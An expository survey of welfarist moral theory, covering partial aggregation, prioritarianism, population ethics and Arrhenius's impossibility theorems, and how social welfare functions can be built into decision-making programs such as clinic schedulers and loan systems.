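Most people surveyed about these cases reject both extremes. *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics* (Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden, 2010) reports that a majority of participants did so. In an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and philosophers, 64 per cent said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh one death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4 per cent gave the utilitarian answer to both questions, and 31 per cent would always prevent the death. People interested in the topic were probably more likely to reply, but Kneer and Viehoff, in *Partial Aggregation*, also found that such intuitions were widespread in three experiments with 383 participants.

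The philosopher Frances Kamm explains these intuitions with her Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, on which some gains and losses are too small to count when much more is at stake for someone else. Voorhoeve (2014) gives the most detailed theory of this kind in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* On his view, a person's claim to help is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. He concludes that we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by their strength.

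Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, proposes a test for whether a weaker claim is relevant to a stronger one. We imagine having the weaker claim and caring about ourselves as much as morality allows, and ask whether we could then put our own claim first. Someone facing paraplegia may use his own resources to save himself, even if a stranger will die as a result, so his claim is relevant to the stranger's. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so that claim is irrelevant. Voorhoeve finds support for his view in the public reaction to Oregon's 1990 ranking of treatments for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Officials put capping teeth above treating life-threatening appendicitis because it was more cost-effective, and the public was outraged. Daniel Hausman attributes the outrage to compassion, but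 Voorhoeve replies that compassion for each person in turn is part of his theory.

His theory uses only facts about how well off people are and how much they stand to gain, so it doesn't challenge welfarism as a view about choice. But it is difficult to combine with a ranking of outcomes. In *On limited aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and that mild impairments are not relevant to death. We should then save ten people from severe impairment rather than one from death, and a hundred from mild impairment rather than those ten. But we should save the one from death rather than the hundred. If each choice produced the better outcome, betterness would be circular. Temkin is willing to say that it sometimes is. Most outcome welfarists will prefer to say that the best outcome is not always the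 one we ought to choose.

The circle also has an odd practical effect. If all three groups can be helped, we should help the ten, because the hundred people's mild claims don't count when a dying person could be saved. If she is beyond help, we should help the hundred. So we must find out whether she could be saved before choosing between the ten and the hundred, even though we won't save her in either case.

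Voorhoeve answers with an example about a spare room. You have no duty to take in an asylum seeker for several months, and you would rather live alone. Then a friend asks to stay, as you once promised he could. You can't refuse him just to protect your privacy, but you could give the room to an asylum seeker instead. His request changes what you may do, even if he never stays with you. This shows that an option we reject can sometimes affect which of the others we should choose. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve still hasn't solved the problems that circular choices cause.

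Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have claims of different strengths. A lifeboat crew is on its way to save a hundred people from mild impairment rather than ten others from severe impairment. The crew then learns that someone in the larger group is dying. If we compare every claim with the strongest one overall, the mild claims no longer count. The ten severe claims then outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn back to save the smaller group, only because the larger group's need has grown.

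We could instead compare each claim only with those of the other group. Suppose ten people facing severe impairment only just outweigh one person facing death. We then add one mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion mild impairments to the other. The single mild claim counts because it competes with severe impairments, but the billion don't because they compete with a death. The dying person's side may now outweigh the other because of that one extra claim. Tomlin tries two further rules and fears that no rule can avoid results like this.

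Mann defends and extends the theory in *The relevance view*, replying to Tomlin. In the abstract of her doctoral thesis, Mann (2026) argues that Voorhoeve's version can't give plausible guidance when there are more than two options unless its defenders accept a "binary contrastive" account of moral reasons. On such an account, the hundred people's claims might be a reason to save them rather than the ten, but no reason to save them rather than the dying person. This describes the circle accurately, but we would still need a way to get from these pairwise reasons to a single choice.

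Joe Horton has objected that views like Voorhoeve's have unacceptable implications when we must make several decisions under risk. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the same problem arises without risk. He attributes it to principles about how our choices at different times must fit together, and rejects those principles. Rejecting them may be right for a single rescuer, who seldom faces a long series of such choices, but it is harder to accept for a health service that makes thousands of decisions about the same population, because a series of individually approved steps can leave everyone worse off, as in Sakamoto's proof.

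### Equality and levelling down

An egalitarian may object to plan C even if Ruth's loss is not her main concern, because it leaves a gap of 36 units between Ruth and Tess. The levelling-down objection is an attempt to show that such a gap can't be bad in itself:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, an outcome becomes better in one respect whenever inequality falls, even if it falls only because the better-off lose.
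2. An outcome can't be better in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect.
3. Moving from (8, 4) to (4, 4) reduces inequality and is better for nobody.
4. So inequality is not bad in itself.

Egalitarians who think that inequality is bad for the people at the bottom will deny the third premise, that levelling down benefits nobody. Other egalitarians must deny the second, that an outcome cannot be better in any respect unless it is better for someone, as must anyone who thinks that deserved punishment can improve an outcome while benefiting nobody. But the second premise is hard to give up when we think of blinding Freddy so that he is no better off than John. This is a problem even for moderate egalitarians, who would never recommend blinding him.

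The alternative is prioritarianism, which Holtug notes is named after the priority view in Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991). Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitudes, who would find it harder to breathe even if nobody lived lower down. Similarly, someone at welfare level 4 has a strong claim to help because 4 is low, whether or not anyone else is at 8. Lowering another person from 8 to 4 does not help the person already at 4, so a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

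Bramble raises distribution as a problem for welfarists who count only levels of welfare, because they seem committed to saying that it is equally good to give the same benefit to John, who is very badly off, or to Freddy, who is very well off. But this follows only if they value outcomes by adding up those levels. If they add up the square roots of the levels instead, raising John from 2 to 4 adds 0.59, while raising Freddy from 20 to 22 adds only 0.22. This formula still uses only levels of welfare, so even a pure welfarist can prefer to help John.

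However, an egalitarian could use the same formula. The square-root rule ranks (8, 4) as equal to both people having about 5.83, which is the average, 6, multiplied by 0.97. We can read the 0.97 as a measure of equality. Levelling down to (4, 4) gives a value of 4 × 1, so equality has improved while the average has fallen. The levelling-down objection therefore doesn't help us choose a formula when people accept the same one for different reasons. It applies to an egalitarian's explanation of the ranking, which mentions equality, but not to a prioritarian's.

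Michael Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that the priority view goes wrong when only one person's welfare is at stake. Suppose someone can have a welfare level of 9 for certain or an even chance of 0 or 20. The gamble averages 10, so it is better for her if expected welfare is the right guide to her interests. But a prioritarian who values each outcome at the square root of its welfare level gives the certain option a value of 3 and the gamble only 2.24. The prioritarian would therefore choose the worse prospect for this person, although nobody else has a competing claim. This seems to treat a choice within one life like a choice between people, the reverse of the mistake Rawls attributed to utilitarians.

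She could avoid this by applying the square root to each person's expected welfare, which gives the gamble a value of √10 and makes it better than the certain 9. But suppose a coin toss will decide which of two people gets 20 and which gets 0. Both have an expected welfare of 10, so she would have to say that tossing the coin is as good as giving each of them 10 for certain, even though the toss is sure to leave one of them with nothing.

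## Choices that change who will exist

Ruth, Sam and Tess exist whichever plan the council adopts, so we can ask who gains and who loses from each plan. Choosing a plan for the next century is harder because the choice will affect when people meet and have children. Different plans may therefore lead to different residents, and to different numbers of them. We then can't compare welfare profiles person by person. The sum and the average of welfare, which always rank plans the same way for a fixed group, may also rank them differently.

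### The non-identity problem

In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit describes two medical programmes competing for one budget. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a condition that would give their child a disability, and treat those who have it. In the second, doctors test women who intend to become pregnant for another condition that causes the same disability. They can't treat this one, but it always disappears within two months, so they advise women who have it to wait before conceiving. Under either programme, 1,000 couples a year would have a child without the disability instead of a child with it. Even with the disability, the children's lives would be well worth living.

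Treatment during pregnancy helps a child who will exist anyway. But a woman who waits two months to conceive will have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. If the health service cancels a programme that advises women to wait, the children born disabled as a result are not worse off, because they would never have existed if their mothers had waited. This is an example of the non-identity problem, in which a choice can seem to make things worse although it is worse for nobody. The problem is widespread because almost any large policy changes when people conceive. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

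Suppose a child's lifetime welfare is 60 with the disability and 80 without it. If we count only gains to children who exist either way, the first programme is worth 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 units a year and the second is worth nothing. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, and would prefer the second if it worked in a few more cases. It is hard to believe that the second is worthless, though someone might give the first some extra weight because the children left without it would have a complaint.

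The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes one reply, that a choice can harm a child without making him worse off than he would otherwise have been. But if the second condition never went away, a woman who had a child would harm him in just the same way, although there seems to be nothing wrong with having him. The reason against conceiving at once in the original case is that a different child could have had a better life.

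This weakens Keller's complaint about values that do no one any good. If existing is not a benefit, the second programme does no good to any child. If existing is a benefit, the programme benefits the healthier children, but cancelling it would also benefit the disabled children who would exist instead. To say that the programme makes things better, a welfarist must compare one child's 80 with another child's 60.

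### Three worlds in a circle

Narrow welfarists, who compare worlds only if somebody exists in both, can't make that comparison. Bramble shows that they also have trouble when worlds share some of their inhabitants:

| World | Adam | Bill | Cassie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | does not exist |
| B | does not exist | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | does not exist | 2 |

Bill is the only person who exists in both world A and world B, and he is better off in B, so B seems better than A. By the same reasoning, C seems better than B because Cassie is better off in C, and A seems better than C because Adam is better off in A. Wide welfarists, who don't think it matters who has which level of welfare, can say that all three worlds are equally good.

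A narrow welfarist could accept the circle and deny that betterness is transitive. But suppose a planner starts with A and revises the plan three times before carrying it out, and each revision leaves everyone in the new plan slightly worse off than they would otherwise be. The first gives Bill 1.9 and Cassie 0.9, the second gives Cassie 1.8 and Adam 0.8, and the third gives Adam 1.7 and Bill 0.7. Each revision is better for the only person who exists both before and after it, yet Adam and Bill end up worse off than under the original plan. The welfarist could avoid this by comparing only worlds with the same inhabitants, but then she could say almost nothing about policies for the distant future.

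### Total or average welfare

Wide welfarists still have to decide how much the number of people matters. Suppose we can bring about one of two populations:

| People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90 | 90,000 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 |

If we rank outcomes by total welfare, any population of people with excellent lives is worse than a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living, because the larger population has more welfare in total. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. He imagined the lives in the larger population as having little in them but potatoes and Muzak.

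Someone who judges populations by average welfare prefers the first population. But she must also think that a single person at 91 would be better than all 1,000 people at 90. Her view goes wrong about suffering too. If everyone's welfare were −90, she would have to count creating more people at −80 as an improvement, because it would raise the average. And if we had to add either one person at −100 or another 1,000 people at 80 to the 1,000 people at 90, she would have to choose the life of torment, because it lowers the average only to about 89.8, while the 1,000 good lives lower it to 85.

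Blackorby and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 10, the 100,000 people at 1 have a total value of −900,000, which avoids the repugnant conclusion. But adding 100 people at 9 lowers the total by 100, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by only 60, so on this view it is again better to add the person who suffers.

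*Eigenism* (2026), a proposed ethics for a future that people share with AI systems, gives less weight to newcomers who have few ties to the existing community. This limits how much any number of barely happy strangers can add to an outcome's value. But it makes a person's welfare count for less because she is a stranger, which few welfarists will accept.

### Arrhenius's theorem

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, proves that no ranking of populations by welfare can meet all of these conditions:

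1. **Dominance:** If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. **Addition:** If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are even worse off.
3. **Limited priority:** For some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one person with slightly negative welfare is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
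4. **No repugnant conclusion.**
5. **No sadistic conclusion:** Adding people with negative welfare is never better than adding people with positive welfare.
6. **No anti-egalitarian conclusion:** A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

The theorem assumes that the ranking is transitive and complete, so that for any two populations, one is better or they are equally good. We can follow the proof with five populations:

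| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| P | 200,000 people at 2 |
| Q | 2,000 at 90 and 198,000 at 1 |
| R | 2,000 at 90 and one at −1 |
| S | 1,000 at 90 and 1,001 at 4 |
| T | 1,000 at 90 and 199,000 at 3 |

Assume that 1,000 is a large enough *n* for limited priority, and that 1,000 people at welfare level 90 are at least as good as any number of people at level 4 or below. If either assumption is false, larger numbers will do.

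- P is at least as good as Q, because it is equal and has a higher average.
- Q is at least as good as R. Both contain 2,000 people at 90, but Q adds people with positive welfare and R adds someone with negative welfare.
- R is at least as good as S, by limited priority.
- S is at least as good as T. To see why, start with the 1,000 people at 90 on their own. They are at least as good as 200,000 people at 4, who are at least as good as T because they are equal and have a higher average. So if S were worse than T, it would also be worse than the 1,000 alone, and adding 1,001 people at 4 would be bad. Adding 199,000 people at 3 would then be at least as bad, so S could not be worse than T after all.
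- T is better than P, by dominance.

The first four steps imply that P is at least as good as T, which contradicts the last. We therefore have to give up at least one condition:

| If we give up | We must accept that | Who accepts this |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | everyone could be better off without the outcome being better | no standard welfarist theory |
| Addition | adding a few people can be worse than adding many who are even worse off | no theory Arrhenius knows of |
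| Limited priority | no number of excellent lives makes up for one life slightly worse than nothing | those who rank by the worst-off person |
| No repugnant conclusion | enough lives barely worth living are better than any given number of excellent ones | those who rank by total welfare |
| No sadistic conclusion | it can be better to create miserable people than happy ones | those who rank by average welfare or use a critical level |
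| No anti-egalitarian conclusion | a population can be better although it is less equal and has less welfare | those who use a formula that Theodore Sider devised but rejects |

Sider's formula orders people from best-off to worst-off, gives the first person full weight, and gives each later person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. If the fraction is a half, two people with welfare levels of 10 and 10 score 15, and two people with levels of 14 and 4 score 16.

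Accepting the repugnant conclusion is perhaps the least objectionable option. Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that no plausible theory can avoid it. But anyone who accepts it because they rank outcomes by total welfare must also accept a worse conclusion, that 1,000 people at −90 together with 200,000 at 1 (a total of 110,000) is better than 1,000 people at 90 (a total of 90,000). In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) proves another theorem that replaces the ban on the repugnant conclusion with a condition designed to rule out results like this.

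Giving up transitivity doesn't help much either. Arrhenius reports that he can restate his theorems without assuming transitivity, as claims about what we ought to choose, and that in some situations every available action is then wrong. Giving up welfarism also isn't enough, because the repugnant conclusion is a problem for any moral theory on which welfare matters when other things are equal (Arrhenius and Andersson 2022, *The Repugnant Conclusion*).

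### Eckersley's argument against a fixed objective

Computer scientists often give a program its goal as an objective function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Peter Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that results like Arrhenius's are a reason not to do this for a powerful AI system:

1. A program that maximizes an objective function ranks all outcomes completely and transitively.
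2. Any such ranking of populations violates at least one strong ethical intuition.
3. A program that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives may act on that violation, with severe results.
4. So such a program should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense.

He had in mind systems such as medical decision support and autonomous weapons, and also bureaucracies that follow rigid rules. He proposed making the objective uncertain instead, which he thought designers could do in two ways.

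One option is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. In the circle of five populations, leaving one pair unranked isn't enough, because if we don't compare P with Q but keep the other four judgements, they imply that Q is better than P, the verdict we wanted to avoid. Eckersley shows that at least two conditions must be left "uncertainly satisfied".

The other is a probability distribution over complete orderings. Each ordering violates at least one of the *n* conditions, so the probabilities that each condition is violated add up to at least 1. At least one condition is therefore violated with a probability of 1/*n* or more. For the theorem above, which has six conditions, that is at least one in six.

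Arrhenius's 2000 theorem doesn't apply to partial orderings, because it assumes completeness. But Arrhenius doubts that a welfarist who can compare people's welfare has any good reason to call populations incomparable, and his 2011 theorem also covers incomplete rankings, so a partial ordering can't meet all the conditions either. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem with the 2011 theorem. Eckersley can reply that a partial ordering doesn't have to meet all the conditions, because a program that leaves S and T unranked doesn't aim to replace S with T, even though it fails to rank S as at least as good.

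This is an advantage if the program can stop and ask someone. If it has to act, it needs a further rule. Suppose T is unranked against both S and a slightly worse version of S. A program that treats unranked options as interchangeable could swap S for T, and then T for the worse version of S. If designers instead give the total view a probability of 60 per cent and the average view 40 per cent, and the program maximizes expected value, it is again following a single fixed formula, which must also violate one of Arrhenius's conditions.

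Eckersley's second premise also supports his conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Arrhenius's theorems show that at least one of our moral beliefs is false. If the false belief is that we must avoid the repugnant conclusion, a program that maximizes total welfare may violate an intuition without making a mistake. Our uncertainty about which belief is false supports Eckersley's caution, and would do so even if nobody had proved a theorem. It is a good reason not to let a powerful system follow one theory of population regardless of the results, but it is not a reason to avoid objective functions altogether. Eckersley ended with two conjectures about how uncertain objectives are related to severe unintended consequences, and the case for his design depends on that relationship more than on the theorems.

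Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, cites Eckersley's argument alongside Arrhenius's and Greaves's work on population ethics. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, favour a parliamentary approach to aligning AI systems. In general, representatives of rival moral theories bargain or vote under such an approach. This would give a system a way to reach a decision when theories disagree, though the designers would have to choose how many seats each theory gets.

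### Which decisions depend on population ethics

Most automated decisions don't change who will exist. A program that assigns a hospital bed, schedules ambulances or ranks search results compares outcomes for people who already exist. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers who judge search and recommendation systems by average performance are implicitly average utilitarians, but that comparing totals would give the same result because the users are the same. Strictly speaking, assigning a hospital bed can change who will exist, because the patient who gets it may go on to have children. But the designers usually can't predict whether this will make the future better or worse, so the possibility gives them no reason to favour one patient over another.

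The problem does affect a computer program that divides a health budget between Parfit's two programmes, and it can affect long-run policy planning. In *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues compared total with average utilitarianism in a leading model of the climate and the economy. They found that the choice between the two makes an important difference to how much mitigation is optimal in the model.

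However, Budolfson and Spears, who both worked on that study, later joined Arrhenius in arguing that population ethics matters less to climate policy than his theorems suggest (*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics*, 2020). Budolfson and Spears explain that politics limits how fast countries can cut emissions. Suppose the total view recommends a cut of 90 per cent by some date and the average view 70 per cent, but governments can manage only 50. Both views then recommend 50. Planners also can't do much about the climate by changing the size of the population. Even if birth and death rates had moved to replacement levels immediately, there would be about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion, and emissions would be only about 10 per cent lower.

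This reply is convincing for policies whose feasible range is narrow, but much less so for decisions about human extinction, where the number of possible people is enormous. In one of Bramble's examples, a whole generation decides to have no children, although any children would have had good lives. On the total view, this could be an immense loss. On the average view, it is a loss only if the later people would have raised the average, and a narrow welfarist may find nobody for whom it is bad. Designers of a system that divides money between treating patients now and reducing the risk of extinction would have to choose between these views or decide how much weight to give each.

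## Turning the criterion into a procedure a machine can run

Suppose the designers of a hospital's scheduling program have agreed on a theory of welfare, a social welfare function and, if they need one, a view about future people. They still have to decide whether the program should calculate the value of every option each time it makes a choice. Outcome welfarism doesn't settle this, because it is only a claim about what makes one outcome better than another. Someone can accept it and still think that a program which calculated welfare for every choice would produce less welfare.

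### Judging choices and making them

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, defended the view that we should judge each act by how much welfare it produces. Critics had objected that nobody can apply this test in practice. Bales replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions.

Railton (1984) drew a similar line between two kinds of consequentialist. A subjective consequentialist tries at every choice to work out which act would do the most good, and then does it. An objective consequentialist thinks the right act is whichever one would in fact do the most good, however the person came to choose it. Railton's "sophisticated" consequentialist wants to meet the objective standard and adopts whatever habits of thought help her to meet it. In an emergency she acts at once, and she doesn't deliberate about which shoelace to do up first.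 If she always had to decide how long to spend on a decision, she would first have to decide how long to spend on *that* decision, and so on. She avoids this regress by getting into the habit of giving important choices more time. (Railton counts knowledge and beauty as good in themselves, so he isn't a welfarist, but a welfarist can use his distinction.)

Some of Railton's cases depend on human weakness. A tightrope walker who reflects on the value of concentration may lose it, and a man who keeps wondering how to behave at a party will behave awkwardly. Programs don't have these problems, but they do need time. An ambulance dispatcher that spends four minutes comparing every possible plan may do worse than one that always sends the nearest vehicle. Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, points out that if calculating takes time or effort, it seems irrational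 by decision theory's own standard. Immediately doing whichever act the calculation would pick would bring the same benefits without that time or effort. But the designers don't know in advance which act that is, so the best they can do is limit how long the program calculates.

How a program decides also affects how people behave. If patients knew that the hospital would cancel a promised operation whenever it calculated that someone else would benefit slightly more, they would stop relying on its promises, and many would be worse off. A program that kept promises might do better by the welfarist standard than one that recalculated every morning.

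The utilitarian R. M. Hare divided moral thinking into an intuitive level, where we follow general principles learned growing up, and a critical level, where we reason as utilitarians. According to *Two-level utilitarianism*, he thought we should move to the critical level when our principles conflict or may not fit an unusual case. A program's designers can do most of the critical thinking beforehand and give it rules for everyday use. But McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, objected that intuitive rules conflict much more often than Hare supposed. A hospital's rules to treat urgent cases first and to keep its appointments will probably conflict every day. So even a program that mostly follows rules needs a way to handle conflicts, either by calculating or by asking a person.

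### The calculation step by step

A program that does calculate can use this formula for the value of an option *a*:

*V*(*a*) = Σₒ *P*(*o* | *a*) × Σᵢ *g*(*w*ᵢ(*o*)).

Here *P*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the program chooses *a*, and *w*ᵢ(*o*) is person *i*'s welfare in that outcome. Prioritarians use the function *g* to give the worse off extra weight. For a utilitarian, *g* leaves welfare unchanged. For each outcome, the program applies *g* to each person's welfare, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the outcome's probability. It then adds these products across all outcomes.

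For example, a rehabilitation clinic has one free place. Ivan's welfare is 1, and treatment has a 50 per cent chance of raising it to 9. Jane's welfare is 16, and treatment has an 80 per cent chance of raising it to 25. If *g* is the square root, the two options have these values:

- **Treat Ivan:** 0.5 × (3 + 4) + 0.5 × (1 + 4) = 6
- **Treat Jane:** 0.8 × (1 + 5) + 0.2 × (1 + 4) = 5.8

The program therefore treats Ivan. Its designers have made a moral assumption at every step:

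| Step | In the example | Moral assumption |
|---|---|---|
| List the options | Treat Ivan or treat Jane | The clinic needn't consider anything else, such as paying for a second place |
| Predict outcomes and their probabilities | Treatment works or fails | Effects beyond these are too remote or too uncertain to count |
| List the people affected | Ivan and Jane | Nobody else has enough at stake to include |
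| Estimate each person's welfare | 1 or 9 for Ivan, 16 or 25 for Jane | One theory of welfare is good enough to use, and we can compare the two people |
| Transform and add | Sum of square roots | The worse off get this much priority, whoever they are |
| Take the expectation | Weight each total by its probability | An even chance of a total of 8 is worth as much as a certain 4 |
| Choose | Treat Ivan | It is right to take the option with the highest value, whatever it involves |

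Small changes at several of these steps reverse the decision. If the designers add up welfare without the square root, treating Jane has a value of 24.2 and treating Ivan only 21. If they estimate Ivan's chance of recovery at below 40 per cent, Jane gets the place even with the square root. She also gets it if they include her mother, whose welfare would rise from 4 to 9 if Jane recovered. Treating Jane is then worth 8.6 and treating Ivan 8.

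Convenience often determines whose welfare designers count. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen and Hooker (2022) discuss a program that decides on mortgage applications. They mention that it could consider the applicants, the bank, its shareholders and the wider community, but they include only the applicants for simplicity.

In *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, Feldman (2006) sets out a similar procedure in nine steps and argues that nobody could follow it. He starts with a simple case where it seems to work. Dr Jill knows that one of drugs A and C would cure her patient completely and the other would kill him, but not which is which. Drug B would cure him with some side effects. If a complete cure is worth 100, death −100, B's cure 75 and no treatment −50, then A and C each have an expected value of 0, and she should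 prescribe B.

Feldman points out that a real doctor could choose from at least 24,000 prescription drugs in the United States, in many doses and combinations. A computer could handle these options, since 24,000 drugs make only about 288 million pairs. Outcomes are harder, because Feldman takes an outcome to be a whole way the world might go. For example, the patient might feel so much better after taking a pill that he and his wife conceive a child, who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. Dr Jill has no idea how good or bad that outcome would be overall, or how likely it is, and a faster computer wouldn't help her find out.

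She can reasonably ignore possibilities like this when they seem about equally likely whatever she prescribes. But Feldman's nine steps don't include this judgement about which effects to leave out, and the designers of a program have to make it before the program starts.

### Equal results or equal chances

The order of the calculation matters too. Suppose option S gives two people 4 units of welfare each. Option R tosses a fair coin and gives one of them 9 and the other 0. The program can average each person's welfare over the two ways the coin might land and then apply *g*, or it can apply *g* to everyone's welfare in each final outcome and then average. If *g* is the square root, the results are as follows:

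| Order of calculation | S | R | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each person's welfare, then apply *g* and add | 2 + 2 = 4 | √4.5 + √4.5 = 4.24 | R |
| Apply *g* and add in each outcome, then average | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | S |

The order makes no difference to a utilitarian, who doesn't take the square root and so values R at 9 and S at 8 either way. A prioritarian has to choose an order. R gives each person better prospects, with an expected welfare of 4.5 instead of 4, but it is certain to leave one of them with nothing. The formula for *V*(*a*) uses final outcomes, so it favours S. It therefore violates the ex-ante Pareto principle, a premise of Harsanyi's argument for adding.

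In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a well-known objection to Harsanyi that also counts against judging only final outcomes. Suppose Ann and Bob are both at 0, and a program can either give Ann a benefit that would raise her to 9 or toss a coin to decide which of them gets it. Either way, one person ends up with 9 and the other with 0, so both options have a value of 3. Yet many people think, as Diamond did, that the toss is better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

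Averaging each person's welfare first explains this, since the toss is then worth 4.24 and giving the benefit directly to Ann is worth 3. But a program that averaged first might never hand over the benefit. Once the coin had landed in Ann's favour, giving her the benefit would still be worth 3 and another toss would still be worth 4.24, so the program would toss again. The designers could prevent this by making the program keep to the result of the first toss, but then its choice would depend on a chance that Bob no longer has.

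A program that judges final outcomes can still use a lottery when both people would gain equally, because this doesn't lower the expected value. It won't use one if Bob would gain slightly more. If the benefit would raise him to 9.61, giving it to him is worth 3.1 and tossing a coin is worth 3.05. Someone who thinks Ann is entitled to a chance will object. A welfarist could answer that getting no chance is bad for a person. For instance, the loser of a fair toss might have a welfare of 0.25, while someone who was never considered has 0. In the original case, where both would gain equally, the toss would then be worth 3.5 and giving the benefit straight to Ann would be worth 3. This answer is plausible if the person finds out and resents it. If nobody ever finds out, the answer depends on a theory of welfare that counts unfair treatment as a harm in itself.

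Published proposals differ on whether to apply the social welfare function before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. In one of Chen and Hooker's models, a mortgage is worth its full amount to an applicant who repays it and nothing to one who defaults, and the program applies the function to each applicant's expected utility. Suppose two applicants each ask for 100 units, the bank has only 100 to lend, and their chances of repaying are 90 and 60 per cent. If the function adds the square roots of their expected utilities, they get 60 and 40. Taking the square root of each possible outcome before averaging would give them about 69 and 31, because that order gives less weight to an applicant who is more likely to end up with nothing.

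Berdoz and Wattenhofer average over final outcomes, but they average power means instead of sums of square roots. The difference matters when people share the same fate. By the formula for *V*(*a*), a coin toss that will leave both people at 16 or both at 0 is worth ½ × (4 + 4) = 4, as much as S. With *q* = ½, the power mean is 16 if the toss goes well and 0 if it doesn't, so the toss is worth 8, twice as much as S. Their measure lowers the value of an outcome for inequality between people but makes no deduction for a risk that everyone shares equally. Both formulas give priority to the worse off, so designers who specify only that still have to choose between them.

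### Where to put the welfare function

The most direct method is to give the program an objective and let it search for the best decision each time. Chen and Hooker call a version of this "post-processing". One part of the system predicts how likely each applicant is to repay, and another chooses the loans that maximize a social welfare function. The designers can change the function without retraining the part that predicts. In the example with two applicants, they would get these results:

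| Applied to expected utilities | Applicant with a 90 per cent chance | Applicant with a 60 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | 0 |
| Sum of square roots | 60 | 40 |
| Sum of logarithms | 50 | 50 |
| Minimum | 40 | 60 |

Another method is to optimize beforehand. The bank sorts possible applicants into classes by their finances, uses a welfare model to find the best rule for each class, and gives the program only the rules. When someone applies, the program finds their class and approves or refuses the loan. Applicants can know the rules in advance, and an auditor can check them. But the program ignores differences within a class, so it may turn down someone with a 95 per cent chance of repaying because most people with similar finances have a much lower one. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, the philosopher Brad Hooker argues that consequentialists should recommend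 a decision procedure dominated by rules. This seems sensible for mortgages, because a bank faces the same kind of choice many times and can check how well its rules are working.

Designers can also build welfare into a program's training. A machine-learning system normally learns by reducing its prediction errors. Chen and Hooker's "in-processing" method has it minimize

prediction error − *λ* × social welfare,

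where a larger *λ* gives welfare more weight. They assign a utility of 0.75 to a reliable applicant who gets a loan, 0.5 to an unreliable one who is refused, 0.25 to a reliable one who is refused, and 0 to an unreliable one who gets a loan and defaults. So refusing someone who would default is good for him. A strict welfarist would ask why prediction errors should count separately at all, since they matter only if they make somebody worse off. There may still be a practical reason to count them, because a system that predicts badly won't know whom a loan would help.

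Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) point out in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* that even a system trained only for accuracy has a kind of welfare function. Maximizing the number of correct predictions is the same as maximizing total welfare if each correct prediction gives the person it concerns one unit of welfare. Correctly diagnosing a cold then counts as much as correctly diagnosing meningitis.

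In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward. If the reward is the social welfare of the resulting situation, the program can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. But it learns partly by making mistakes, and when it sets taxes or assigns hospital beds, those mistakes hurt people. Berdoz and Wattenhofer rule out this trial and error for critical decisions and rely on a model of society instead. Developers do train large language models with rewards, but Rosenfeld and Xu wrote in 2026 that most research on this still used a single reward score and hadn't made welfare a core design principle.

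All these methods require somebody to write down a welfare function. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, call this approach "top-down" and contrast it with "bottom-up" systems, which learn to make ethical decisions by observing what people do. A bottom-up system could pick up moral distinctions that its designers wouldn't think to write down. A welfarist has less reason to trust it, since the people it observes may be selfish or prejudiced, or may care about things other than welfare.

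### Do hard constraints abandon welfarism?

Designers can also limit which actions a program may consider, so that it chooses the permitted action with the highest *V*(*a*). Many constraints only describe what is possible. Rosenfeld and Xu mention the number of jobs available and the amount of money a bank can lend, which don't challenge any moral theory. But they also mention limits on how many posts a social media platform may block, which are meant to protect free speech and can rule out the option with the most welfare.

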